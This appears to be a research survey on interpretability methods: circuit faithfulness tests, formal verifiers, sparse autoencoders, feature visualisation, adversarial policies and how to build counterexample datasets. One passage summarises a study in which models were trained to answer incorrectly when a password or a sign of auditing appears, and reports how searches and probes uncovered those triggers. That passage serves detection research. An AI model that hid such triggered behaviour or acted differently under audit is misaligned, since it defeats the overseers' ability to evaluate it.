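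$$D = \sum_k p(k)\,\ln\frac{p(k)}{q(k)},$$

where $p(k)$ and $q(k)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to answer $k$. When the model is almost certain of an answer, a divergence of 5 means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 0.7%.

| Circuit | Mixed pairs, mean | Mixed pairs, worst | Original pairs, mean | Original pairs, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
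| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The last two columns show why the mean of 5.15 needs care. The researchers who found the indirect-object circuit tested it with corrupted prompts that changed only the names and kept the same place and object. Mixing all the prompts changes the place and object too, which makes the test much harsher. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harsher test by arguing that the published explanation gives the object and place no role in choosing the name. If that is right, the values that other components carry about them should do no harm. The test is fair for this broader claim, but a circuit that fails it may still pass the narrower comparison its discoverers built it for.

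Some failures remain even with the original pairing. The worst pair was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In the ten worst pairs, the model correctly predicted the recipient every time, while the circuit predicted the giver. The greater-than circuit did much better. In its ten worst mixed pairs, its most likely answer always matched the model's. Their outputs differed most when the clean prompt had a late year, such as 1694, and the corrupted one had an early year, such as 1601, because the two prompts then allow very different sets of answers.

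Six of the ten worst mixed pairs for the indirect-object circuit involve a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that normally dormant parts of the model outside the circuit become active when romantic objects appear. These objects were also among those with the largest divergences in the full set of pairs, although some other objects had large divergences too.

The top ten are weaker evidence for this idea than they seem. They contain only six different clean prompts, one of which appears four times, and the worst pair involves a basketball. In all ten, someone with a typically male name gives something to someone with a typically female name, and the corrupted prompt contains only typically male names, so gender would fit the list at least as well as romance. A ranking like this can suggest hypotheses, but testing them requires new prompts that vary the object and the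 names separately.

Random sampling can also limit how common large disagreements are. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso estimate an upper bound on a high percentile $x_p$ by sorting $n$ independent samples and taking a value $\hat{x}_p$ slightly further up the list. With a safety margin $\epsilon$, the probability that the bound holds is

$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \geq x_p) = F\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\ n, p\big),$$

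where $F$ is the cumulative binomial distribution. For the 99th percentile, a margin of 0.005 and 95% confidence, the answer is 1,049 samples. The researcher then takes the sixth-largest divergence as the bound. It is too low only if fewer than six samples come from the worst 1% of pairs, when the average number is about ten.

The million mixed pairs reuse the same 2,000 prompts, so they are not independent, and the study counts them as only 1,000 samples for this purpose. The bound also doesn't limit how bad the worst 1% can get, and a sample of this size can easily miss rare kinds of prompt.

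### Checking a circuit with a verifier

A verifier can cover the inputs that sampling misses, but it normally checks a single network. Hadad and colleagues therefore joined the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, with both halves reading the same image. In the circuit's half, every excluded component outputs zero. The verifier then tries to prove that

$$\big|f(z)_k - f_C(z)_k\big| \leq \delta \quad \text{for all } z \in \mathcal{Z},$$

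where $k$ is the correct class and $\mathcal{Z}$ contains every image that differs from one of three starting images by at most a small amount in each pixel.

Setting the excluded components to zero is an arbitrary choice, so a second test lets their values vary. The circuit runs on a fixed image $x$, while the full network runs on another image $z$, which can be anywhere in a region around $x$. The components excluded from the circuit take their activations from the run on $z$. If the circuit passes, no image in that region produces activations that move the circuit's output too far from the network's output on $x$.

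The algorithm for finding a circuit starts with the whole network and works backwards from the last layer. It removes each component in turn and restores it unless the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still passes. The sampled version, used for comparison, follows the same steps but tests each removal only on the three starting images. The table shows averages for the first test, in which the excluded components output zero.

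| Images | Sampled: size | Sampled: faithful across the region | Sampled: time | Verified: size | Verified: faithful across the region | Verified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 17 min |
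| Runways (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 3 min |

The percentages for sampled circuits exclude the 1% to 5% of cases where the verifier timed out. Verification made the circuits slightly larger but took thousands of times as long, on networks with at most 72 components. The runway network has eight filters, and the verified circuits kept 6.8 of them on average. When Hadad and colleagues doubled the allowed change to each pixel, the average rose to 7.9, and a circuit that keeps almost the whole network explains very little, even though it is bound to be faithful.

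The results also depend on what counts as a disagreement. For the digits, the circuit's score for the correct class had to stay within 2 points of the network's. Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring the winning digit to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. When circuits were found and tested under that rule, 73.0% of the sampled circuits passed. Many of the failures in the table may therefore be cases where the scores differ by more than the limit but the answer stays the same.

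In the second test, the sampled circuits passed between 33.3% and 63.3% of the time, depending on the dataset and on whether the search had set the excluded components to zero or to their average values. The verifier timed out more often here, in up to 31% of cases on the photographs. All the circuits from the verified search passed again. On the digits, they were also smaller than the sampled ones, with 17.0 neurons instead of 19 or 20.

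When a verifier rejects the removal of a component, it may have found an image on which the circuit and the network disagree. The algorithm uses only the verdict and puts the component back, so the study produced no dataset of these images. Hadad and colleagues did examine a few altered images as illustrations. For a photograph of a bird, the verified circuit included a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. Much of the alteration lay below the bird, and this filter was the only one in that layer of the circuit with a strong positive response there. The filter may help the circuit stay faithful on that image, but a single example cannot establish this.

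### When adding a component makes a circuit worse

A larger circuit seems as if it should always be at least as faithful as a smaller one inside it. Hadad and colleagues give a counterexample with three hidden units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x),\quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x),\quad h_3 = x,\quad \text{output} = h_1 - h_2 + h_3.$$

For any $x$ between 0 and 1, the first two units cancel and the output is $x$. The table shows the output for $x = 1$ when the excluded units are set to zero.

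| Units in the circuit | Output |
|---|---|
| $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ | 1 |
| $h_2$, $h_3$ | 0 |
| $h_1$, $h_3$ | 2 |
| $h_1$, $h_2$ | 0 |
| $h_3$ | 1 |

The circuit containing only $h_3$ reproduces the full network's output exactly. Adding $h_1$ breaks the match, and adding $h_2$ as well restores it. An algorithm that starts from the full network and removes one unit at a time stops immediately, because removing any one unit changes the output. It returns all three units even though $h_3$ alone is enough. A verifier does not help, because it correctly reports that each of these removals changes the output.

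Hadad and colleagues prove that growing a circuit can never break it if the test meets two conditions. The excluded components must take values from a region at least as large as the one the inputs come from, and the network must be able to produce every combination of those values. Adding a component to the circuit then replaces a varying value with one that the test already covered. Under these conditions, removing components one at a time leads to a circuit that breaks if any further group of components is removed.

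The condition about combinations is hard to meet. In the example, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so the network never produces a high value of one with a low value of the other, and the proof does not apply. A researcher could test such combinations anyway, but the circuit containing only $h_3$ would fail. Grant and colleagues found that mixing parts of natural activations tends to create unnatural ones, which suggests that real networks will rarely meet the condition exactly.

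Faithfulness on a region of inputs also differs from stability when the dataset changes. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the second problem by running a circuit-finding algorithm on many random subsets of the data. They keep a component only if a large enough share of the runs include it. If each run drops every example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ and the required share is $\tau$, the decision about that component stays the same, with high confidence, under up to

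$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or replacements. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this gives five changes. The method also improved the circuits in practice, with up to 80% fewer components and up to 56% higher accuracy than ordinary circuits.

A researcher who replaces natural data with counterexamples makes far more than five changes. Even if every run agreed, a guarantee against 100 changes would require each run to drop more than 99% of the data. The method can therefore filter out components that depend on a few unusual examples, but it cannot guarantee that natural data and counterexamples will yield the same circuit.

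### Circuits that should make the same mistakes

In the worst pairs for the indirect-object circuit, the circuit failed where the model was right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied cases where the model is wrong. A circuit that explains a model's behaviour should also reproduce its mistakes. They generated 100,000 indirect-object prompts and found 884 on which GPT-2 small ranked the giver's name above the recipient's. The template determines the correct name, so these errors are easy to confirm, but they came from ordinary sampling rather than a search for failures.

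The published circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.956. It chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. Three circuits from automated methods matched the model on between 11.4% and 41.7% of the prompts it got wrong. A circuit that always gave the correct name would explain none of the model's errors, but it would still agree with the model more than 99% of the time because the model is so rarely wrong.

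The rarity of errors is only part of the reason circuits reproduce them less well. In a set of multiple-choice science questions, Google's Gemma 2 got 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Models may also tend to make mistakes when two answers are almost tied, so that a small inaccuracy in the circuit can flip the choice. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. In this comparison, for a Llama model on the same kind of questions, the circuit's agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below its 54.9% agreement on errors. The gap remained for every indirect-object circuit, so near-ties do not explain those results.

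In a follow-up with one automated method, Zhang and colleagues changed the data used to find the circuit, giving the model's errors half the total weight. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. With 500 errors and 500 correct answers, agreement was 44.2% on errors and 91.4% on correct answers. The experiment comes close to directly comparing failures with natural data, because the network, task and method stay the same. But it tests only how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior, which is one part of explaining the model, and it does not show whether errors from a targeted search would have been more useful than sampled ones.

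Revising the published circuit worked better. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. They rewarded additions that reproduced more of the network's errors and penalised those that made the circuit larger or reduced its agreement on correct answers too much. The final version had 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, it reproduced 75.1% of the network's 225 errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Overall agreement hardly changed, because the revised circuit reproduced 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers.

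Almost any additions would have produced some improvement. Random sets with the same structure reached between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. Biasing the original circuit towards the giver's name reached 20.4%, with the same agreement on correct answers as the revised circuit. The selected additions did much better than either, which suggests that they restored something specific to the errors. However, the revised circuit is a much more complicated explanation, since the original had only 26 heads.

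Zhang and colleagues then looked at what the added heads do in the 137 newly reproduced errors. The original circuit contains heads that detect the repeated name and steer later heads away from copying it. Some of the added heads read the object in the sentence and change this steering signal. Copying only the changed signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the information that the added heads had read from the object with information from the word "snack". The revised circuit gave the right name on 107 of the prompts. When they kept the steering signal fixed during this replacement, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so that signal carries much of the object's influence.

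This helps settle the earlier argument about mixed pairs. The published explanation left out the object, but the object can affect which name the model chooses. But the two studies used different prompts, and neither shows that romance is the relevant property. Zhang and colleagues could not tell which aspect of the object's meaning matters.

Accounting for the last few disagreements can require a very large circuit. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured this on the same task with a further-trained copy of GPT-2 small. The circuit needed 1,000 connections to reach an average faithfulness of 85%, but 16,000, about half of the model's total, to reach 95%. A second copy, trained to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs, needed 1,000 connections for 85% and 2,000 for 95%. Some of the difficulty may therefore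 come from how the network learned the task rather than from the method used to explain it.

### Revising what a neuron is said to do

The same loop can improve a description of a single neuron. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, based on text that activated them. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations on other text. They also had GPT-4 write new sentences to test a description, recorded how the neuron responded, and asked GPT-4 to revise the description to fit, which raised the scores.

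The choice of test sentences determines which mistakes this corrects. Suppose the description is "mentions of music" but the neuron responds only to questions about what a song means. Sentences written to fit the description will include some about concerts or pianos. The neuron will not activate on those, which will show that the description is too broad. A description that is too narrow is harder to catch. The BERT neuron described earlier responded to questions about songs in one dataset and to dated events in another. If the description mentions only songs, every sentence written to fit it may activate the neuron, and the test will seem to confirm the description. Finding the other pattern requires text that does not fit the description, and ordinary Wikipedia sentences were enough in that case.

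People can also disagree about whether a sentence fits a verbal description. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) avoids this by writing the explanation as a symbolic rule. A solver then either proves that the rule matches a circuit exactly on a stated set of inputs or returns a counterexample. In a model the size of GPT-2, this approach verified a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks, on 1,280 prompts. To make the check possible, the researchers removed the model's normalisation steps after training and replaced some of its attention heads with programs, so the proof applies only to the altered model and those prompts. Such guarantees are not yet possible for unaltered transformers of modern size. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), methods that prove claims about circuits still work only on small models.

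## Do searched inputs reveal features that natural data hides?

Researchers can look through natural data for the inputs that activate a unit or feature most, or they can search for inputs that activate it even more strongly, whether or not those inputs would occur naturally. Several teams have compared the two approaches directly, mostly in image networks, where natural inputs have worked better.

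### Optimised images and photographs

To optimise an image for a unit, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the unit's activation. It also applies constraints that make the result look less like noise. In principle, such an image can separate things that photographs usually show together. A dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face, so photographs can't easily show which of the two a unit responds to.

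Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well optimised images and photographs help people predict the response of a unit in Inception V1, an image classifier. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, either all optimised or all photographs. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with optimised images. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 91% and 72%. Experts did no better than other participants.

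The task favours photographs in one respect, because the two new images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network handles natural inputs. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment did not test whether anyone had learned how a unit responds to unnatural ones.

The weakly activating images may have introduced another bias. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated a later version of the task but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information. Participants still scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another, probably by using the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer. This strategy should work best with photographs, because the wrong answer was also a photograph that activated the unit weakly. But it can't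 explain the photographs' whole advantage, because when Borowski and colleagues showed one strongly activating image and no weak ones, people still scored 73% with a photograph and 64% with an optimised image.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that should suit optimised images better. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, should choose the copy with visible eyes. Optimised images still had no clear advantage over photographs and other alternatives. Accuracy was 68% with optimised images, 66% to 67% with the alternatives, and 60% with no example images.

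*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a larger experiment, with nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. Photographs helped participants more than optimised images did in every network. When the researchers made the task slightly harder by drawing the new photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, accuracy fell almost to chance with optimised images and dropped sharply with photographs. Knowing what activates a unit most is therefore little help in predicting how it responds to other inputs.

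Newer optimisation methods produce clearer images. *VITAL* (2025) reports that its images did better than those from other methods in a study with 58 participants. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the MACO method helped people predict a unit's response better than the older method tested by Borowski and colleagues. But the MACO experiment did not include photographs, so it cannot show whether the gap with photographs has closed.

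These experiments show that an input chosen for its extreme effect on a unit can be a poor guide to that unit's usual behaviour, but they are not direct evidence about verified failures. An optimised image maximises one unit's activation and need not violate any specification, while a counterexample state can look ordinary, like the taxi with four units of fuel. The experiments also measure human understanding, which a probe or an autoencoder doesn't need.

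### Searching for text that activates a feature

Text is harder to optimise than an image because a program can't change a word by a tiny amount. It has to replace whole words or word fragments, using gradients to guess which replacements will help. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested such searches on 205 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma and Llama models. They used methods that penalise improbable text, and counted only results about as predictable as human writing. For about 95% of the features, the text found by search activated the feature more strongly than the best example from a text corpus.

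Part of this advantage may come from the size of the corpus. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) points out that the datasets researchers search are usually smaller than the model's training data. A larger sample of natural text might contain stronger examples too.

Searched inputs corrected the explanations of two features studied by Graham and colleagues. The corpus examples for one feature mostly mentioned recent celebrities, but the search found text mentioning famous people from the past that activated it more strongly, so the feature was broader than the corpus suggested. The other feature had a misleading automatic description, and the search showed that it responded mostly to the number 1. These two cases were selected, so they don't show how often searches correct an explanation.

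Cardoso and colleagues asked three people to rate how clearly searched texts showed the patterns behind 60 features. With a basic search method, texts that produced higher activations were generally easier to interpret (correlation 0.645). Penalising unnatural text made little difference, so a text can look like gibberish and still reveal the pattern. However, the highest rating required the pattern to match the corpus examples, and the same pattern in a different language scored lower, so a text that revealed something absent from the corpus would also have scored lower. The ratings therefore show that searches can recover known patterns, but are a poor test of whether searches find new ones.

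A search can also miss inputs that activate a feature strongly. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated a search from the same starting text, the final activations typically varied by about a fifth of the strongest corpus activation. A search that finds only weak activations may have got stuck before reaching stronger ones.

Graham and colleagues came closer to searching for failures in their study of models with hidden triggers. They trained some models to answer science questions incorrectly if the prompt contained a password or suggested that someone was auditing the model. Data without the trigger would never reveal this behaviour. They searched for text that made wrong answers more likely. The search found a one-word password in 5.1% of attempts, but never found a longer password or the audit trigger.

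They then trained a probe to detect the audit trigger and searched for text that activated the probe's direction. The resulting texts made the model answer incorrectly in nearly 100% of cases. An internal direction can therefore be a much better search target than the output. But training that probe required examples of the trigger, which a researcher looking for an unknown failure wouldn't have.

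### What failures could add to a sparse autoencoder

Training gives a sparse autoencoder no reason to represent a property that never occurs in its data. The training loss also shows how common a property must be to earn an entry. Suppose a property adds an amount $b$ to the network's activations along its own direction, at right angles to everything else. It does so in a share $p$ of the states. Without an entry for this property, the reconstruction error in each such state is $b^2$. With one, the autoencoder can choose a weight $z$ that minimises

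$$(b-z)^2 + \lambda z.$$

The best choice is $z = b - \lambda/2$, provided that $b$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. Averaged over the whole dataset, the entry reduces the training loss by

$$p\left(b - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

The number of entries is limited, so training may leave out a rare property in favor of a common one. With $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, an entry for a property found in one state out of 10,000 lowers the average loss by 0.000081. The loss would fall further if that entry instead captured a finer distinction among common states that lowers it by 0.001.

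If we add 1,200 failures with the rare property to a million natural states, 100 of which already have it, the property's share rises to 0.13% and the saving to about 0.00105, just enough for the property to get the entry. But the same arithmetic applies to anything else the failures have in common, including quirks of the search that found them.

The choice of training data can matter a lot when autoencoders are used to study refusals. Earlier research had found a single direction in language models' activations that largely controls whether they refuse a request. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) tried to rebuild this direction from a few autoencoder features in a small Qwen chat model. An autoencoder trained on web text failed. Its most relevant feature was too coarse and worked less well for steering than the refusal direction itself. An autoencoder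 trained on chat data reconstructed the direction better and had more useful features for steering.

The successful autoencoder learned from ordinary conversations rather than searched failures. This result supports training on data that contain the behaviour of interest, which can be natural data if the behaviour is common enough. Failures should help most with features that matter mainly when the network fails. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised autoencoders for rare concepts, and *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) extends existing autoencoders to new domains. The second approach might suit a small set of failures, because it starts from features already learned on a much larger dataset.

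A feature that appears only after training on new data may come from the autoencoder's random starting weights rather than from the data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those weights. In one case, using autoencoders with 131,000 entries trained on a Llama model, only 30% of the features appeared in both. An autoencoder trained with failures could therefore share only 30% of its features with one trained on natural data even if the failures had no effect.

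Small datasets make this worse. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders can reconstruct activations well after training on relatively little data, but need much more to reliably learn the same features across runs. An autoencoder trained on a few thousand counterexamples could therefore reconstruct activations well even if most of its features would change in a second run. Features may not carry over to other data either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, features related to whether a question is answerable transferred inconsistently to new kinds of questions.

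Contrastive sparse autoencoders use pairs of inputs to separate shared features from those that distinguish the two inputs. In 2024, Yoann Poupart applied this idea to pairs of better and worse lines of play in a chess network, and judged the features mainly by inspecting them. The method would also work on a counterexample and its nearest passing neighbour, though Poupart didn't test that use.

### Rules that a verifier can check

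Instead of looking for individual features, researchers can look for combinations of activations that predict an output. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that does this and can then try to prove the resulting rules. It runs the network on a dataset, records the activations at one layer, and labels each input by whether the output has a chosen property. A decision tree then learns to predict the labels from the activations. Each path through the tree that leads to a single label becomes a rule of the form

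$$\sigma(F_l(x)) \Rightarrow P(F(x)),$$

where $F_l(x)$ is the activations at layer $l$, $\sigma$ is a set of conditions on them, and $P$ is the output property. A condition might require one neuron to be on and another to be off.

To check a rule, the tool uses Marabou, a network verifier, to search for an input that meets the rule's conditions but lacks the output property. The search covers only the range of pixel values and activations seen in the training examples that fit the rule. If Marabou proves that no such input exists, the rule holds throughout that range. If it finds one, the input is a counterexample to the rule, though not necessarily a mistake by the network.

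In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule fitted about 78% of the test images of 5s. However, its conditions concern a layer of ten neurons, which are apparently the scores for the ten digits. If so, the rule means little more than that the network answers 5 when the score for 5 is high and the others are low.

A rule for the digit 2 was more informative because it used the on or off states of 15 neurons in an earlier layer. It fitted 18% of the test images of 2s, and 95% of the test images that met its conditions were correctly classified as a 2. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine wrong answers and run out of time on the other three. The rules that are most informative about a network's internal workings may also be the hardest to prove.

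Gopinath and colleagues also looked for rules that predict failures. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, and collected 97 photographs of cars and trucks that it had misclassified and 400 that it had classified correctly. The tool could choose from 263,168 activations per image. One rule for misclassification used three of them and was always right on the training images.

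Neither rule did noticeably better than chance on the test set, although the paper presents the results as promising. The reported percentages imply that 49 of the 149 test images (33%) were errors. The rule for errors picked out 11 images, of which four (36%) were errors. The rule for correct answers was right 67% of the time, the same as the share of correct answers in the test set. With so many activations and so few failures, a tree can easily find a combination that fits the training images by accident.

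### States the network rarely visits

The main worry about searched inputs is still that they may activate rarely used parts of the network. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) measured how unusual the activations become when a search succeeds, using simulated robots that play simple games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. In one game, an opponent tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line.

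The researchers trained new opponents to beat fixed policies, much as later researchers did with KataGo. In the running game, the adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent, and the runner's losses are genuine failures, as in Go.

To measure how unusual the runner's activations were, Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 of them at each of 20,000 time steps against a normal opponent. They fitted a mixture of 20 bell-shaped distributions to these activations, which assigns every activation vector $h$ the log-likelihood

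$$\ln p(h) = \ln \sum_{k=1}^{20} \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(h;\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of the $k$th distribution, $\mu_k$ is its centre, and $\Sigma_k$ describes its spread. A low value means activations like $h$ are rare against the normal opponent. They did the same for policies in the other games. Activations against the adversary had the lowest likelihood.

But an opponent that moved at random produced activations that were almost as unlikely, and it won less than 1% of games in running and sumo, so unusual activations alone don't explain the failures. How unusual activations look also depends on which opponents they are compared with. In sumo between humanoid robots, the researchers had fitted the mixture to a single opponent, so even other normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as the random one did.

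These states still matter because someone can drive the network into them. The adversary controlled only its own body, and it trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the victim. Anyone assessing whether the runner is safe needs to know what it does in such games, even if they are rare in normal play.

These states can also reveal how the network uses information. Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner by fixing that part of its input at a typical starting value. The table shows how often the opponent won.

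| Runner | Normal opponent | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see the opponent | 78% | 1% |

Seeing the other robot helps the runner against a normal opponent but makes it lose against the adversary. Someone who removed this input only in normal games would correctly find that the policy benefits from it, but would miss the serious weakness it creates. This is one of the clearest cases of searched failures revealing something that natural data hides, although it concerns an input rather than a hidden feature.

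The argument is weaker for inputs that could never reach the network in use, because researchers have little reason to study the unusual activations those inputs produce. A robot can lie on the ground, and anyone can type strange text into a chatbot, but few people can control every pixel that a car's camera records.

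## How should a counterexample dataset be built and compared with natural data?

A search can return thousands of failures that all come from one flaw, and researchers learn little from a failure without a comparable success. Software engineers have dealt with both problems for decades, and most steps in the following procedure adapt their practice. The procedure is a proposal, since nobody appears to have tested the whole of it on neural networks.

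### Specification and replay

The specification should include the starting conditions, because a rule such as "the taxi never runs out of fuel" may hold for a ten-unit tank and fail for a six-unit one.

The next step is to replay every counterexample on the deployed system. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of a computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour to match. These networks misled every verifier they tested. Ordinary networks aren't built to do this, but rounding differences can still make a borderline violation disappear. It makes sense to record the activations during the replay, because an interpretability tool that runs the network at a different precision could record a run without the violation.

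The dataset should include one state from each failing run, the last from which the policy could still have succeeded. In the invented taxi example, that is the state just before the taxi turns north, when it has four units of fuel.

### Counting flaws instead of failures

Different runs can still repeat the same flaw, which can badly distort a count. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) fuzzed an old version of the program cxxfilt and collected 57,142 inputs that crashed it, then ran every input on 812 versions of the program to see which fix stopped which crash. Almost all the crashes came from nine bugs. A common rule that compares which code each input runs would have counted 57,044 distinct crashes. Another rule, based on the chain of function calls at the moment of the crash, would have counted 595. About 16% of the second rule's labels also covered more than one bug, so it would have discarded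 real bugs as duplicates. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for tools that fuzz device firmware, reports that such rules still overcount some bugs and miss others.

A neural network has no history of fixes. Instead, one can retrain the network slightly on a single failure and see which other failures disappear. Failures that disappear together probably share a flaw, although a broad change, such as a taxi now avoiding driving north altogether, could correct unrelated failures too. Activation patching could also supply the repair, but then we would be using an interpretability method to choose the data for judging interpretability methods.

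Duplicates do the most harm when they appear in both the training set and the test set, because a probe can then score well by recognising near copies of states it has already seen. All states from one search run should therefore go into the same set, together with their partners. This may not be enough if different runs find the same flaws. In the cxxfilt experiment, every run found the same three bugs, which account for 98% of the crashing inputs, so a split by run would have tested almost entirely on bugs that were also in the training set. Where researchers can group failures by flaw, they should also hold out whole flaws to test whether an explanation extends beyond the failures that suggested it.

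The number of failures is a poor measure of their variety. In the insulin task studied by Le and colleagues, a fuzzer produced the most violations, but on average they were about half as far apart as those from the team's search (35 against 72 on their distance measure). In a maze task, the fuzzer's violations were more varied. A dataset should therefore come with the average distance between its failures, their average distance from natural data, and an estimate of the number of flaws.

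### Choosing a partner for each failure

Software engineers were searching for the passing run closest to a failing one long before researchers began patching activations in neural networks. In *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics*, Groce, Chaki and colleagues used a model checker to find a failing run of a program, then searched for the most similar run that met the specification. One of their test programs warns aircraft about possible collisions, and one faulty version of it used "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". The specification had the form "if A, then not B". In the nearest successful run, A was false, so the specification held regardless of B and the comparison revealed nothing about the fault.

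When Groce and colleagues required A to stay true, the nearest successful run had one input changed from 500 to 504, and the first calculation to give a different result was on the faulty line. They scored each explanation by the share of the program that an ideal reader could skip while looking for the fault. The average score rose from 0.58 to 0.88 across the four faulty versions that needed such a requirement.

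Similarly, if the taxi specification covers only taxis with a passenger on board, the nearest neighbour that passes may be an empty taxi. The partner should therefore meet every condition that makes the rule apply. One of the four aircraft versions also had to require that the warning system was switched on, and only someone who understood the program could have added this condition.

Comparing a failure with the nearest success does not always work better than comparing it with a random one. Renieris and Reiss (2003), in *Fault Localization With Nearest Neighbor Queries*, tested both on 109 small faulty programs. When they measured similarity by which blocks of code ran, a random successful run did slightly better. When they also used how often each block ran relative to the others, the nearest run scored 10 percentage points higher on average. Researchers who pair network states should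 likewise try more than one distance measure and include random partners for comparison.

Renieris and Reiss also gave each faulty program equal weight in their averages, although the number of failing tests per program ranged from 1 to 518. Averages over counterexamples should likewise give each flaw equal weight, unless the aim is to describe how often each flaw occurs.

### One component, two correct averages

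Suppose that one natural state in 1,000 leads to a failure. Patching a certain component changes the policy's preference for the right action by 2.0 in those states and by 0.1 in all others. Its average effect on natural data is

$$0.001 \times 2.0 + 0.999 \times 0.1 \approx 0.102,$$

and its average effect on the failures is 2.0. The first figure describes how much the component matters in ordinary use, and the second how much it matters when the policy fails. Removing every failure from the natural data would lower its average only to 0.100, so nobody could discover the component's role from that average.

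If one in a thousand natural states produces a failure, collecting 200 failures by ordinary sampling takes about 200,000 states. That may be feasible for a small policy in a fast simulator, and natural failures are then the better choice because ordinary sampling doesn't distort how often each type appears. If the failure occurs once in ten million states, collecting 200 would take about two billion states. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation a search could save on language models. For outputs with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the search estimated the probability with over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling on average, including the computation used to set up the search.

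### Reweighting searched states

If researchers know how often the search returns each state, they can recover a natural average from searched data. Let $p(x)$ be the natural frequency of state $x$, $q(x)$ its frequency in the search, and $e(x)$ the effect measured there. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_p[e(x)] = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,e(x)\right].$$

In the example, a dataset could be half failures and half successes, with each half otherwise sampled as in natural data. Each failure would then have a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each success a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The weighted average is again 0.102.

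Reweighting also matters when studying only failures. Suppose 90% of natural failures come from a flaw where the component's effect is 2.2, and 10% come from a flaw where it is 0.2, so the average effect is 2.0. If a search finds 10% of its failures from the first flaw and 90% from the second, the average is 0.4. Weighting failures from the first flaw by 0.9/0.1 and those from the second by 0.1/0.9 restores the average of 2.0.

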